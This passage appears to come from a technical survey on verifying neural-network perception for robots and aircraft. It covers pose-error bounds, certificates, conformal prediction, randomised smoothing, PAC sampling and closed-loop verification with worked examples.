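The drawback is a looser bound. If each of the bracket's two keypoints is accurate to 1 pixel, $\rho$ is 1.41 and the inequality allows the gap to change by up to 4 pixels. The guaranteed distance error is then 12.8 mm, about twice the true maximum of 6.3 mm. To meet the 7 mm tolerance, the verifier would have to prove that each keypoint is accurate to 0.55 pixels.

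Aviation engineers have derived analytic bounds for PnP under different assumptions. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) bounds the pose error that a consistency check on the keypoints could miss during a landing. It assumes random noise of known size in each keypoint and faults in at most one or two of them. The bound grows in proportion to the noise. At 1 km from the runway, the bound along the flight path falls from over 400 m with 4 keypoints to about 32 m with 20. Bounds for the full pose are about ten times as large as those for position alone. The detector's fault rate and uncertainty estimates need checking before anyone relies on these figures. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) applies a related method to spacecraft. For each image, it computes a set of poses that contains the true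 pose with a stated probability.

The triangle-inequality argument also assumes that PnP finds a pose that fits the predictions to within $\rho$. The engineer can't prove this in advance, but the program can measure the fitting error for each image while the robot is running and keep the arm still if the error exceeds $\rho$.

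## Guarantees checked at run time or estimated from samples

Keeping the arm still when the fitting error exceeds $\rho$ is a run-time check. It tests one answer for one image already taken, so it needs no proof about the network and works with networks of any size. But nobody knows in advance how often the check will fail and stop the robot. Statistical methods address this by running the pipeline on a sample of images and bounding how often it fails.

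### Finding every pose that could explain the image

*Perception with Guarantees*, by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, aims to find every camera pose that could have produced a given image, without using a neural network. The target is a flat shape of known dimensions, such as the number painted on a runway, which the paper describes as a set of convex polygons. The method uses an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness, and treats its output as a black-and-white image in which a pixel is on if it touches the target.

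The program does most of its computation in advance. It divides the range of possible poses into six-dimensional boxes. For each box and each corner of the target, it computes an image region that contains the corner for every pose in the box. The convex hull of a polygon's corner regions then contains the whole polygon. The pixels that these hulls touch form an outer image, and no pose in the box can turn on a pixel outside it.

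When the camera takes a picture, the program compares it with each box's outer image. If a pixel outside the outer image is on, no pose in that box could have produced the picture, so the program discards the box.

The program then shrinks the remaining boxes. It can do this because it stores each corner's position as a linear function of the pose plus a bounded error, and all corners share the same pose variables. Suppose one box allows the bracket to be up to $X = \pm 5$ mm off-centre and $500 + D$ mm away, with $D$ between −10 and 10. The horizontal positions of its two ends, in pixels from the image centre, are

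$$\text{right: } 80 + 1.6X - 0.16D + e_1, \qquad \text{left: } -80 + 1.6X + 0.16D + e_2, \qquad |e_1|, |e_2| \le 0.2.$$

The picture shows the right end between 83 and 84 and the left end between −77 and −76. Adding the two formulas gives $5.6 \le 3.2X \le 8.4$, so $X$ lies between 1.75 and 2.63 mm. Subtracting them shows that $D$ is within 4.4 mm of zero. The right end alone would leave $X$ between 0.75 and 3.63 mm and wouldn't narrow the distance.

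Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff simulated a landing with 100 random poses and three runway markings. The computed set contained the true pose every time. The table gives averages for images of 200 by 200 pixels.

| Marking | Boxes in total | Boxes left after the comparison | Volume left after the comparison | Volume left after shrinking | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 30 | 5,979 | 41.6 | 1.29% | 0.16% | 2.8 |
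| Letter R | 3,966 | 28.5 | 4.28% | 0.30% | 2.1 |
| Stripes | 1,405 | 30.8 | 4.82% | 0.64% | 2.1 |

The preparation took between 10 minutes and 1.9 hours. In six dimensions, a small remaining volume can still cover a wide range along each axis. If the method narrowed all six ranges equally, 0.16% of the volume would span 34% of each range, and 0.64% would span 43%. The simulated distances span 300 m (assuming the units are metres), so the remaining uncertainty in distance could exceed 100 m. The actual sets are tighter when the camera is close to the runway, but the results don't include their width along each axis.

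The second experiment used 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign, taken from 0.5 to 1.5 m away. A motion-capture system recorded the true poses, and every set again contained the true pose. On the raw images, 5.5% of the volume remained, and the calculation took 3.4 seconds. Simple denoising reduced these figures to 1.2% and 2.1 seconds. If the remaining volume is spread evenly across the pose dimensions, 1.2% still covers almost half of each range, or about half a metre in distance.

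The guarantee assumes that the target has the stated shape, is clearly visible and is the only object in the image, although the method can allow for some uncertainty in the shape and the camera parameters. It also assumes that noise changes at most 1% of the pixels, a limit the researchers set empirically, and never turns off a pixel on the target's edge. Denoising is therefore safe only if it preserves every edge pixel. The comparison step must also tolerate stray pixels, or a single one could rule out the true pose. The published formula has no such tolerance, although the experiments presumably relaxed the comparison. The theorem covers only noise-free images.

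Under these assumptions, the guarantee covers every pose in the chosen range, not only neighbourhoods around sample photographs. But for the bracket, the engineer would need a way to separate metal from tray in an ordinary photograph, and that step would need its own guarantee.

### Certificates for learned pose estimators

A run-time check can also test a pose that was estimated using a network. The test needs evidence that did not come from the network, because a wrong pose can still fit the predicted keypoints. If both of the bracket's predicted keypoints are 3 pixels too far to the right, a pose 1.9 mm to the right of the true one fits them perfectly. For the same reason, a proof that PnP found the best possible fit doesn't show that the pose is correct.

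Talak, Peng and Carlone (2022), in *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, use a point cloud from a depth sensor. Their system, C-3PO, detects keypoints in the cloud with a network and then moves them to improve the match between the object's 3D model and the measured points. It issues two certificates:

- Observable correctness means that the model, placed at the estimated pose, agrees with the measured points.
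- Non-degeneracy means that the measured points are sufficient to determine a single pose.

If both certificates hold, the theorem guarantees that the estimate lies within a stated distance of the truth. The second certificate is necessary because several poses can fit equally well. In one example, the sensor captures only part of a cap, and the model matches the visible points at a clearly wrong pose.

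The certificates also help with training. C-3PO can train on unlabelled data by using its own observably correct answers as labels. The share of such answers eventually approached 100% in many tests. *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023) extends this to several pose estimators running side by side, with one certificate in 2D and one in 3D. *CRISP* (2024) estimates the object's shape as well as its pose and checks whether the measured points lie close to the estimated surface.

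Some later certificates are score thresholds without a proven error bound. *Box Pose and Shape Estimation and Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Warehouse Automation* (2025) validates one such score, an IoU, against hand-labelled images of 1640 by 1232 pixels. When the IoU exceeded 0.95, the keypoint error averaged less than 10 pixels. That suffices for choosing training labels, but an average doesn't bound the error on any particular box.

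A certificate for the whole object can also hide an error in one part. In *Part-wise Certified State Estimation of Articulated Objects from Passive Stereo*, Debonnet, Higuchi and colleagues (2026) track a carton with eleven hinges while a robot folds it. They use two colour cameras, because depth sensors are least reliable at the edges of thin parts. Their program fits a 3D model of the carton to detected corners. A corner passes if it lies within 4 pixels of its position in the fitted model and its positions in the two images agree geometrically to within 2 pixels. The frame passes if at least 12 corners pass in each image and the scale is correct to within 5%.

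A frame can meet these conditions even if one panel is completely hidden, and the fit still returns an angle for that panel. Debonnet and colleagues therefore added a test for each part, which normally requires at least three passing corners on that part and a median error below 3 pixels. In their test session, the system placed 29 end panels more than 10 mm from their true position. The frame test accepted 12 of them, and the part test accepted none. Even if the 29 cases were independent, the part test's true acceptance rate for such errors could still be as high as 10%.

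### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled images to turn each estimate into a set that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, apply it to keypoints. For each image in a calibration set, they compute a score

$$s = \max_k\; p_k\,\|\mathbf{q}_k - \hat{\mathbf{q}}_k\|.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{q}}_k$ is the predicted position of keypoint $k$, $\mathbf{q}_k$ is its true position, and $p_k$ is the highest probability in its heatmap. The score is large when the network is confident and wrong.

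Suppose the engineer has 19 photographs of the bracket with measured poses, and the four largest scores are 2.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9. The threshold for an error rate $\varepsilon$ and $n$ photographs is the $\lfloor (n+1)\varepsilon \rfloor$-th largest score. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is the second largest, 1.2. If a new photograph comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has a 10% chance of taking one of the top two places, so with 90% probability it is at most 1.2.

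In the new photograph, the two heatmaps have peak probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first true keypoint then lies within $1.2/0.6 = 2$ pixels of its prediction, and the second within $1.2/0.4 = 3$ pixels. The guarantee covers both keypoints at once because the score uses the larger of their errors.

Yang and Pavone then collect all poses whose projected keypoints fall inside these circles. The true pose belongs to this set exactly when the true keypoints lie in their circles, so the 90% guarantee also applies to the pose. The method requires no linear approximation and no assumption about how PnP works. If the bracket's predicted gap is 160 pixels, the true gap is between 155 and 165 pixels and the true distance is between 485 and 516 mm. The guarantee is valid but too loose for a tolerance of 7 mm.

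On photographs of eight objects on a cluttered table, the sets contained the true pose in about 90% of cases for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 60% for $\varepsilon = 0.4$. These figures are slightly inflated, because the 200 calibration images were also among the 1,214 test images. Many of the sets were large, and for some images the bound on the rotation error was 180°, which excludes no rotation. Computing the worst pose in a set took about 8 seconds.

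Later methods are faster. *CLOSURE* (2024) needs less than 0.3 seconds on a GPU, but it approximates the set from the inside, so it can miss the worst pose and understate the error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone, 2025) encloses the whole set in an ellipsoid. Its fast version takes 39 milliseconds and its tighter version takes 548, while the paper's own implementations of Yang and Pavone's bounds take 238 and 3,671 milliseconds. The ellipsoid can be long in the viewing direction, where the uncertainty is greatest, so its volume for position is often several orders of magnitude smaller than that of Yang and Pavone's bounds.

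But they calibrate each keypoint separately, which weakens the guarantee. With ten keypoints at 90% each, the guaranteed probability that all ten are correct is zero, because the failures could fall on different images and leave every image with at least one. On their three datasets, 91% to 93% of the individual keypoints were inside their sets, but only 56% to 73% of the true poses were. Shaikewitz and colleagues present this as a correction to Yang and Pavone, whose score avoids the problem by taking the maximum over all keypoints. The ellipsoids contained 86% to 91% of the true poses, but only because they are larger than the sets they enclose.

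### What the 90% refers to

The probability in conformal prediction is an average over the random choice of both the calibration photographs and the new one, so the true coverage for a particular calibration set can be lower. With 19 calibration photographs, about one set in twenty gives a true coverage below 77%. With 200, that figure is about 86%.

The 90% is also an average over all kinds of images, so coverage could be 98% in daylight and 60% at dusk. Similarly, if the robot grasps only when the pose set is small, fewer than 90% of those grasps may be safe. If the set is small enough in 20% of the images, and these include the 10% where the set excludes the true pose, half of the grasps rely on a set that excludes it. The engineer can avoid this mistake by counting failures only among the calibration images where the robot would have grasped.

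The guarantee also fails when the calibration images come from a single video, because consecutive frames are not independent. Yang and Pavone could treat their images as independent because the dataset contains at most one photograph per viewing direction. The guarantee also fails against an adversary who chooses the image after calibration, since they can pick one with an unusually high score.

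Changes in the scene are the most common threat to these guarantees. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada measured their effect in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. They trained and calibrated a keypoint network on computer-generated images of a satellite and tested it on photographs of a physical model under soft light and under a harsh lamp. They then used a generative network to make the synthetic images look like the photographs and repeated the calibration. In the table, "missed" means the program returned a set of poses that did not contain the true one. In the remaining cases, no pose fitted all the circles, which at least warns the user.

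| Intended coverage | Calibration images | Soft light: covered | Soft light: missed | Harsh lamp: covered | Harsh lamp: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Synthetic | 80.4% | 8.0% | 66.0% | 18.1% |
| 90% | Altered | 93.6% | 2.9% | 92.9% | 2.9% |
| 70% | Synthetic | 10.4% | 43.5% | 1.5% | 26.0% |
| 70% | Altered | 92.1% | 1.3% | 87.9% | 3.1% |

The altered images restore the coverage mainly by enlarging the circles. In two example photographs at the 90% level, the median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The restored coverage is not guaranteed, because it depends on how similar the network's errors are on altered and real images, and nobody can check this without labelled real images. The test conditions were also favourable, because the generative network had trained on the test photographs, though without their labels.

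### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with a majority vote. The program makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most frequent label. For camera motion, it can draw random camera movements instead of random pixel noise. If the movements along one axis have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning label has a probability of at least $p > \tfrac12$, the vote cannot change for any movement smaller than

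$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A small movement shifts the distribution of random views only slightly, which limits how many votes can change.

Suppose a classifier tells brackets from bolts, and the engineer draws 1,000 sideways movements with $\sigma = 2$ mm. Even if all 1,000 votes are for "bracket", the engineer can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.9931, which gives $R = 4.9$ mm. With 10,000 unanimous votes, $R$ rises only to 6.4 mm.

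The guarantee covers every movement up to $R$, including the most harmful one. The 0.1% risk comes entirely from the random draws the engineer makes to estimate $p$. It doesn't depend on how often the camera shakes, so an adversary who moves the camera by less than $R$ can't increase it.

However, the guarantee applies only to the majority vote. Liu and colleagues stress in their work on YOLO that certifying a smoothed detector doesn't certify the original one. The robot therefore has to run the network hundreds or thousands of times per image, using a view of the scene from each randomly chosen position. The formula also assumes that movements add up, so that moving by 3 mm and then by 2 mm produces the same view as moving by 5 mm. This is true for a 3D model of the scene, but only approximately true when a photograph is warped repeatedly, because each warp blurs the image a little. The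 2024 method for camera motion avoids rendering so many views by putting the randomness in the image plane instead.

For outputs that are numbers, such as the edges of a detector's box, the median can replace the majority vote. If the input moves by half a standard deviation of the noise, the new median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original outputs, apart from sampling error. This gives a range for each number, and the next stage can use these ranges as its input set.

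### Sampling the original detector

Liu and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and aim for a weaker, probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With confidence $1 - \beta$, the detector finds the object in a fraction of at least $1 - \alpha$ of the allowed images, weighted by a probability distribution the engineer chooses.

Their method estimates a range for every output of the network in two steps. A first batch of random images shows how much each output tends to vary. A second batch determines how far to stretch all of these ranges, by one common factor, so that they contain every output of every image in the batch. Because the second batch determines only that factor, the number of images it needs doesn't depend on the number of outputs:

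$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 2 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this is about 2,440 images. The solver then checks non-maximum suppression over the whole range, as described earlier. If it finds a violation, the program estimates from more samples how close the network's real outputs come to the violating output. If they stay far enough away, it removes the area around that output and tries again. The program also reports "unsafe" if it reaches a fixed limit on attempts.

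The engineer can get the same guarantee much more simply by running the complete detector, including non-maximum suppression, on 688 random images and checking the final boxes. If all of them are correct, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that at least 99% of the allowed images would pass, because $0.99^{688}$ is just below 0.001. The same arithmetic bounds the success rate of a robot policy from repeated trials. The longer method is still useful when a later stage needs ranges for the outputs, or when the formal check exposes a weakness that did not appear in the samples.

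A PAC guarantee allows failures on up to 1% of the input set, and an adversary needs only one of them. For pixel-wise norm balls, sampling random images gives very little information about the worst case. If a score depends equally on all 12,288 values in the bracket crop and each value varies at random within its limit, the changes mostly cancel. An adversary who pushes every value in the harmful direction moves the score 192 times as far as the standard deviation of the random changes. No practical number of random samples would find such an image.

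PAC guarantees are more informative for sets with few parameters. If the only change is that every pixel brightens or darkens by the same amount, 1% of the set is a small part of the brightness range. The engineer still has to choose a distribution, and a uniform distribution may give little weight to the dim light that the skylight produces every winter afternoon. As with proofs of local robustness, each new photograph needs its own check, which here takes another 688 runs.

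### Whether a probability is enough

In *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and Zhao argue that probabilistic guarantees are "not enough for safety-critical scenarios due to false positive certificates". A false positive certifies a property that the system does not have. For small movements, their deterministic method also needs less computation than smoothing, so there is little reason to accept the risk in those cases.

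Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't provide a deterministic guarantee, but consider it the most practical way to verify YOLO in a reasonable time. For a full-size detector, the realistic alternative is a proof about a smaller network that isn't intended for use. Engineers also accept small failure probabilities for brakes and sensors. Deterministic guarantees can also depend on measurements, as the 1% noise limit for the event camera shows.

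Both sides have a point, because "probability" refers to different things in these methods. The risk of an unlucky sample is cheap to reduce. In the simple test of the detector, lowering $\beta$ from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples the number of images, from 688 to 2,062. With that much confidence, false certificates are no longer a serious objection. Reducing the share of failures that the guarantee permits is far more expensive:

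| Permitted share of failures | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction: labelled images, at least | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |
| Simple test of the detector ($\beta = 0.001$) | 688 | 6,905 | 69,075 |
| Liu and colleagues' formula ($\beta = 0.001$) | 2,440 | 29,000 | 336,000 |

A computer can generate the images for the last two rows, but each calibration image in the first row needs a measured pose. More images cannot remove the third risk, which is that the scene changes after calibration or someone deliberately chooses the inputs.

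For the bracket, a statistical guarantee may be enough if a failed grasp only drops the part and the tray, lamp and camera stay the same. Such a guarantee is much harder to justify for a landing aircraft. At ten images per second, a one-minute approach uses 600 pose estimates, whose errors are correlated because consecutive images look alike. Adding the individual risks bounds the total risk without assuming independence. To keep the total below 1%, each estimate can have a failure probability of at most 1 in 60,000, which requires at least 59,999 labelled images from comparable approaches.

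## Verifying perception together with the controller

Each of the 600 pose estimates in a landing approach affects how the controller steers the aircraft, which changes the next image the camera captures. The same estimation error can shrink over time in one system and grow in another, so a bound on the error in a single image does not by itself prove that the system is safe.

### One error bound, three outcomes

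So far, the bracket-picking arm has taken one photograph and then moved. Suppose instead that it has a camera on its gripper and corrects its path several times a second. Let $x_t$ be the sideways offset between gripper and bracket in millimetres. The pipeline measures this offset with an error $e_t$, which a proof limits to 1 mm, and the controller moves the gripper back by $k$ times the measured offset:

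$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,(x_t + e_t) = (1 - k)\,x_t - k\,e_t, \qquad |e_t| \le 1.$$

If the offset is at most $r_t$ now, it is at most $r_{t+1} = |1 - k|\,r_t + k$ after the next correction. The table shows how this bound changes from a starting offset of 4 mm.

| Gain $k$ | Start | 1 correction | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 9 |
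| 2.2 | 4 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 20.1 | none |

A badly calibrated camera that doubles every offset turns a gain of 1.1 into 2.2, which no engineer would choose.

In the middle row, if the proof of the 1 mm bound covers only images taken at offsets of up to 5 mm, it no longer applies after the second correction, and the 9 mm limit is then unproven too. With a gain of 0.5, the gripper never leaves the region where the bound holds.

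The worst case can also be too pessimistic, because the error has to change direction at every correction to approach 9 mm. A network that always reads 1 mm too far to the right would leave the gripper only 1 mm off, even with a gain of 1.8. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a reason to verify whole systems, since a moving vehicle can often survive an occasional wrong answer that would make a proof about the network alone fail.

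### The missing map from state to image

In general, the loop has the form

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = f\big(\mathbf{x}_t,\; \pi(h(g(\mathbf{x}_t, \mathbf{w}_t)))\big).$$

The camera $g$ turns the state $\mathbf{x}_t$ and everything else that affects the image, $\mathbf{w}_t$, into an image. The perception stages $h$ turn the image into an estimate, the controller $\pi$ turns the estimate into a command, and the machine's motion $f$ produces the next state. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the computation from that set. The machine is safe as long as these sets avoid the unsafe states. If a step adds no states to those already found, the result holds for all later steps.

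The engineer has equations for $f$, code for $\pi$ and weights for $h$, but no formula for $g$. The earlier input sets avoided this problem by starting from a photograph, but the loop passes through states that nobody has photographed. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) gives the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". People understand this description, but it doesn't define a set that a verifier can use.

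### A camera model written as a network

If a scene is simple enough, the formula for the image can be derived from geometry. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) verifies a landing controller that receives a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image. The runway consists of two straight edge lines, and a pixel is on if a line crosses it.

They rewrite this camera as a ReLU network with hand-chosen weights. The perspective formula contains a division, which ReLUs can't represent exactly, so they describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. The remaining question is whether the line crosses any of a pixel's four sides. Two segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, and with the new coordinates, each of these checks compares the signs of two weighted sums. ReLUs can do this because $|a + b| = |a| + |b|$ exactly when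 $a$ and $b$ don't have opposite signs. (One check needs a product of coordinates, which the method supplies as an extra input.)

The construction takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for the two lines in a 16-by-16 image. A 64-by-64 image would need more than half a million.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry join this network to a controller with two layers of 128 neurons and divide the space of states into $16^3 = 4{,}096$ cubes. They then work backwards from the safety requirement:

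1. Compute where the aircraft goes from each cube if the command differs from the one at the cube's centre by at most $\mu$.
2. Increase $\mu$ until the aircraft could reach an unsafe state. They settled on 1.1.
3. Use a neural network verifier to prove that the command really varies by no more than this within each cube.

The third step averaged 76 seconds per cube, so all 4,096 would take about three and a half days. The published timings cover 100 random cubes and the first 500, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry conclude that the controller as a whole is safe. The safety requirement is also modest, since the aircraft only has to avoid one region of unsafe states for the next 20 time steps, or two seconds of flight if each step is one 0.1-second sampling period. The speed is constant and the aircraft always points towards the runway.

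They also state that their network reproduces the camera's images exactly. That can't be true at the moment a line enters a pixel, because a ReLU network is continuous and its output can't jump from 0 to 1. A larger gap is that the model produces line drawings without the noise, texture, markings or shadows of a photograph, so the proof doesn't cover a network that receives real runway images. Shoukry's later *Perception with Guarantees* applies geometry to real images, but in the other direction, from image to pose.

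### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, instead learn the missing map from the aircraft's state to an image. Their controller is a neural network that steers a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s, using images from a wing camera reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, at random positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of runway. They then trained a generative network on these images to produce an image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two latent variables that represent remaining differences, such as which part of a centre-line dash is in view.

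The generator and the steering network combine into one network with four inputs, which an ordinary verifier can analyse. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each, for all allowed values of the latent variables. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that, from heading errors of up to 10°, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

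These guarantees cover only the images that the generator can draw. For each training image, Katz and colleagues used the verifier to find the closest image the generator can draw. In the worst match, an edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. The test is useful for comparing generators, and it showed that another one had learned to draw only the gaps between dashes. But the proof may not hold even for the training images, because a close match is not enough, as with Hanspal and Lomuscio's segments. The test also didn't include any images from outside the training set.

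The result has two further limits. After the first verification runs, Katz and colleagues cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced faulty images near the limits of the original range. They report little loss by their distance measure. The aircraft also stays near the centre indefinitely in the analysis, but at 5 m/s it would leave the 200-metre stretch in 40 seconds.

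### Errors within a step and between steps

The method also overestimates where the aircraft can go, and Cai and colleagues trace this to two causes. Both appear in the gripper example with a gain of 0.5, cells 1 mm wide and a starting offset between 3 and 4 mm.

| Method | After 1 correction (mm) | Rounded to whole cells | After 2 corrections (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound the command, then the motion | 0.5 to 3.0 | 0 to 3 | −1.0 to 2.5 |
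| Bound command and motion together | 1.0 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2.0 |
| Bound both corrections together | 1.0 to 2.5 | no rounding | 0 to 1.75 |

The first row combines the largest offset with the smallest correction, which cannot occur because a large offset always causes a large correction. Cai and colleagues call this one-step error and remove most of it by treating the motion as part of the network. Rounding to whole cells causes multi-step error, which they reduce by chaining two or three rounds of the loop into one larger network before rounding.

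On the taxiing problem, the aircraft's final region covered 661 cells with Katz and colleagues' method. Including the aircraft's motion in the analysis reduced it to 383 cells, and chaining two steps reduced it to 240. The chained steps required an exact analysis with star sets. α,β-CROWN failed here because its first rough bound on the steering angle was so wide that the tangent in the equations of motion became infinite.

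The other test is a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. Its generator produces images with about 3,000 values each, 24 times as many as the runway images, and one version of the system contains 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers. By comparison, most networks in the 2023 contest for verifying control systems had only a few dozen neurons. The next table divides distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. "Unsafe" means that a simulation found a collision, and the last two columns are for three chained steps.

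| System | Images per second | Unsafe | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 | about 3,520 | about 5,740 | about 740 |
| With attention | 10 | 3,517 | 5,707 | 776 |

Without chaining, the analysis of the convolutional system at 20 images per second proved no cell safe, not even for an almost stationary car 60 m from the obstacle. Each cell is 0.6 m long. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves at most 15 mm between images, but after its position is rounded to whole cells, it could be anywhere in the next cell. In the analysis, the car therefore moves forward 40 times too fast and never comes to a complete stop.

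This also explains why fewer images per second made the proof easier. The car moves further between images, so the rounding matters less. But actual control became slightly worse, with 1.7% more unsafe cells at 10 images per second, so an engineer who judged the two designs by their verified rates would choose the worse one.

The convolutional and attention layers make this a real advance in scale, but the variety of images may be very small. Each of the four latent variables ranges over only ±0.01. If the generator was trained on a range similar to the runway generator's ±1, the proof covers little more than one appearance of the road at each distance. Cai and colleagues say that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

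### Scenes assembled from moving parts

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), Estornell, Jung and Everett build the image from cut-outs instead of using a learned generator. Each object has its own picture and a mask marking the pixels it covers. The state determines how far each cut-out turns and shifts. For a double pendulum, the angle of the upper arm rotates one cut-out, and both angles together place the other. This is the approach suggested earlier for a bracket moving over a still tray, extended to several objects and a control loop.

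For each cut-out, DeepG computes linear bounds on the pixels and on the mask. Each pixel of the finished image is a blend, $\alpha Y + (1 - \alpha) B$, where $\alpha$ is the mask value, $Y$ the object's brightness and $B$ the background's. Suppose a dark arm with grey value 60 partly covers a pixel whose background is 200, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The blend is $200 - 140\alpha$, so it lies between 88 and 172. Bounding the two terms separately would give a range of 52 to 208, which includes values darker than the arm and brighter than the background. Estornell and colleagues therefore pass the linear bounds to a modified version of CROWN, which partly accounts for the fact that both terms depend on $\alpha$. The same tool then bounds the command and the next state.

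The tests used three simulated control problems: a pendulum, a double pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. The controllers are six-layer fully connected networks that take colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 values. At that size, bounding the image took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the double pendulum. Increasing the number of pixels 100-fold made this take only 7 to 36 times as long.

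The computed sets stay useful for several steps but loosen with each one. For the double pendulum, they loosened fastest with the largest images. Estornell and colleagues suggest that large images may be harder to bound, or that the controller trained on them may behave more erratically. Each image size has its own controller, so the experiments don't separate these explanations. The experiments also compute only reachable sets and don't prove any safety requirement, such as keeping the pole upright.

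The unproved step here is dividing the scene into parts. This division suits these simulators, which draw flat shapes on a plain background. But a flat cut-out doesn't reproduce a real bracket's thickness, its shadow, or the way it reflects the lamp differently as it turns. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real-world use would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

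### Contracts that leave out the image

Researchers at the University of Illinois instead ask how large the perception error can be before the machine becomes unsafe. They need only the controller and the equations of motion to answer this. The answer is a contract, a rule that specifies the acceptable estimates for each true state.

For the gripper with a gain of 0.5, the contract depends on the requirement. The table gives the largest acceptable error in either direction.

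| True offset | If the offset must never grow | If it must stay within 4 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4 mm | 4 mm |
| 2 mm | 2 mm | 6 mm |
| 0.1 mm | 0.1 mm | 7.9 mm |

Hsieh and colleagues use a requirement of the first kind for a car that follows a lane. They divide the states into cells and collect at least 300 simulated images for each. They fit a regression to these images to find how the network's estimate typically relates to the true value, including any constant bias. An optimiser then finds the largest radius around this typical estimate within which every estimate still meets the requirement. Finally, they replace perception in the controller's C code with the set of estimates within this radius and check the result with CBMC, a program verifier.

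The network itself never enters the proof, so its size doesn't matter. The car uses LaneNet, a published lane detector whose input is 512 by 256 colour pixels, followed by curve fitting and a change of perspective. A second case study, a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, uses a ResNet-18. (The farm robot's unsafe set, as printed, requires it to be both too far sideways and badly misaligned. The text treats either as a failure, so the "and" is presumably a slip.)

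To check whether the network keeps to the contract, Hsieh and colleagues measure the share of acceptable estimates on test images, which they call precision. Precision exceeded 90% in several of the smallest cells but was low when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. As the gripper table shows, a rule that the offset must never grow leaves almost no room for error close to the target, although a small deviation there is harmless. The low scores therefore result from the requirement and are weak evidence about the network's performance.

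The 2022 version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, adds a statistical confidence statement to these percentages. As in conformal prediction, they are averages over the test conditions, and the 2021 paper warns against reading them as probabilities of safety. At 20 images per second, 90% precision allows two unacceptable estimates every second. Each one breaks the assumption behind the proof, though most may do no harm.

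In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) learn the contract as a logical formula. A decision-tree learner proposes a formula that accepts all the estimates observed on a set of images. A verification program then searches for an accepted estimate that would break the requirement. If it finds one, the learner proposes another formula. The final contract provably keeps the system safe if the equations of motion are right and perception obeys the contract. Astorga and colleagues state that nobody can formally prove that perception obeys the contract, because no specification defines which images belong to which state.

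One recommendation is to check the contract on test drives, using extra sensors to measure the car's true position. This can reveal more than watching whether the car leaves its lane. A bad estimate on a dry road at low speed may have no visible effect, but it still violates the contract if it would be dangerous in another situation the contract covers.

Later work applies contracts to pipelines with several stages. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses two flight control systems with 6 and 12 state variables, compared with three in the first case studies. Their perception combines several learned and hand-written stages. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025), from the same group, analyses a landing system based on keypoints. Its contracts require a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that falls along every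 path the aircraft can take. The method searches for the range of lighting and other conditions in which this holds. It uses rendered images and pictures from Google Earth, which brings it closer to real scenes than a simulator alone, but it still relies on data to establish that the contract covers the network's estimates.

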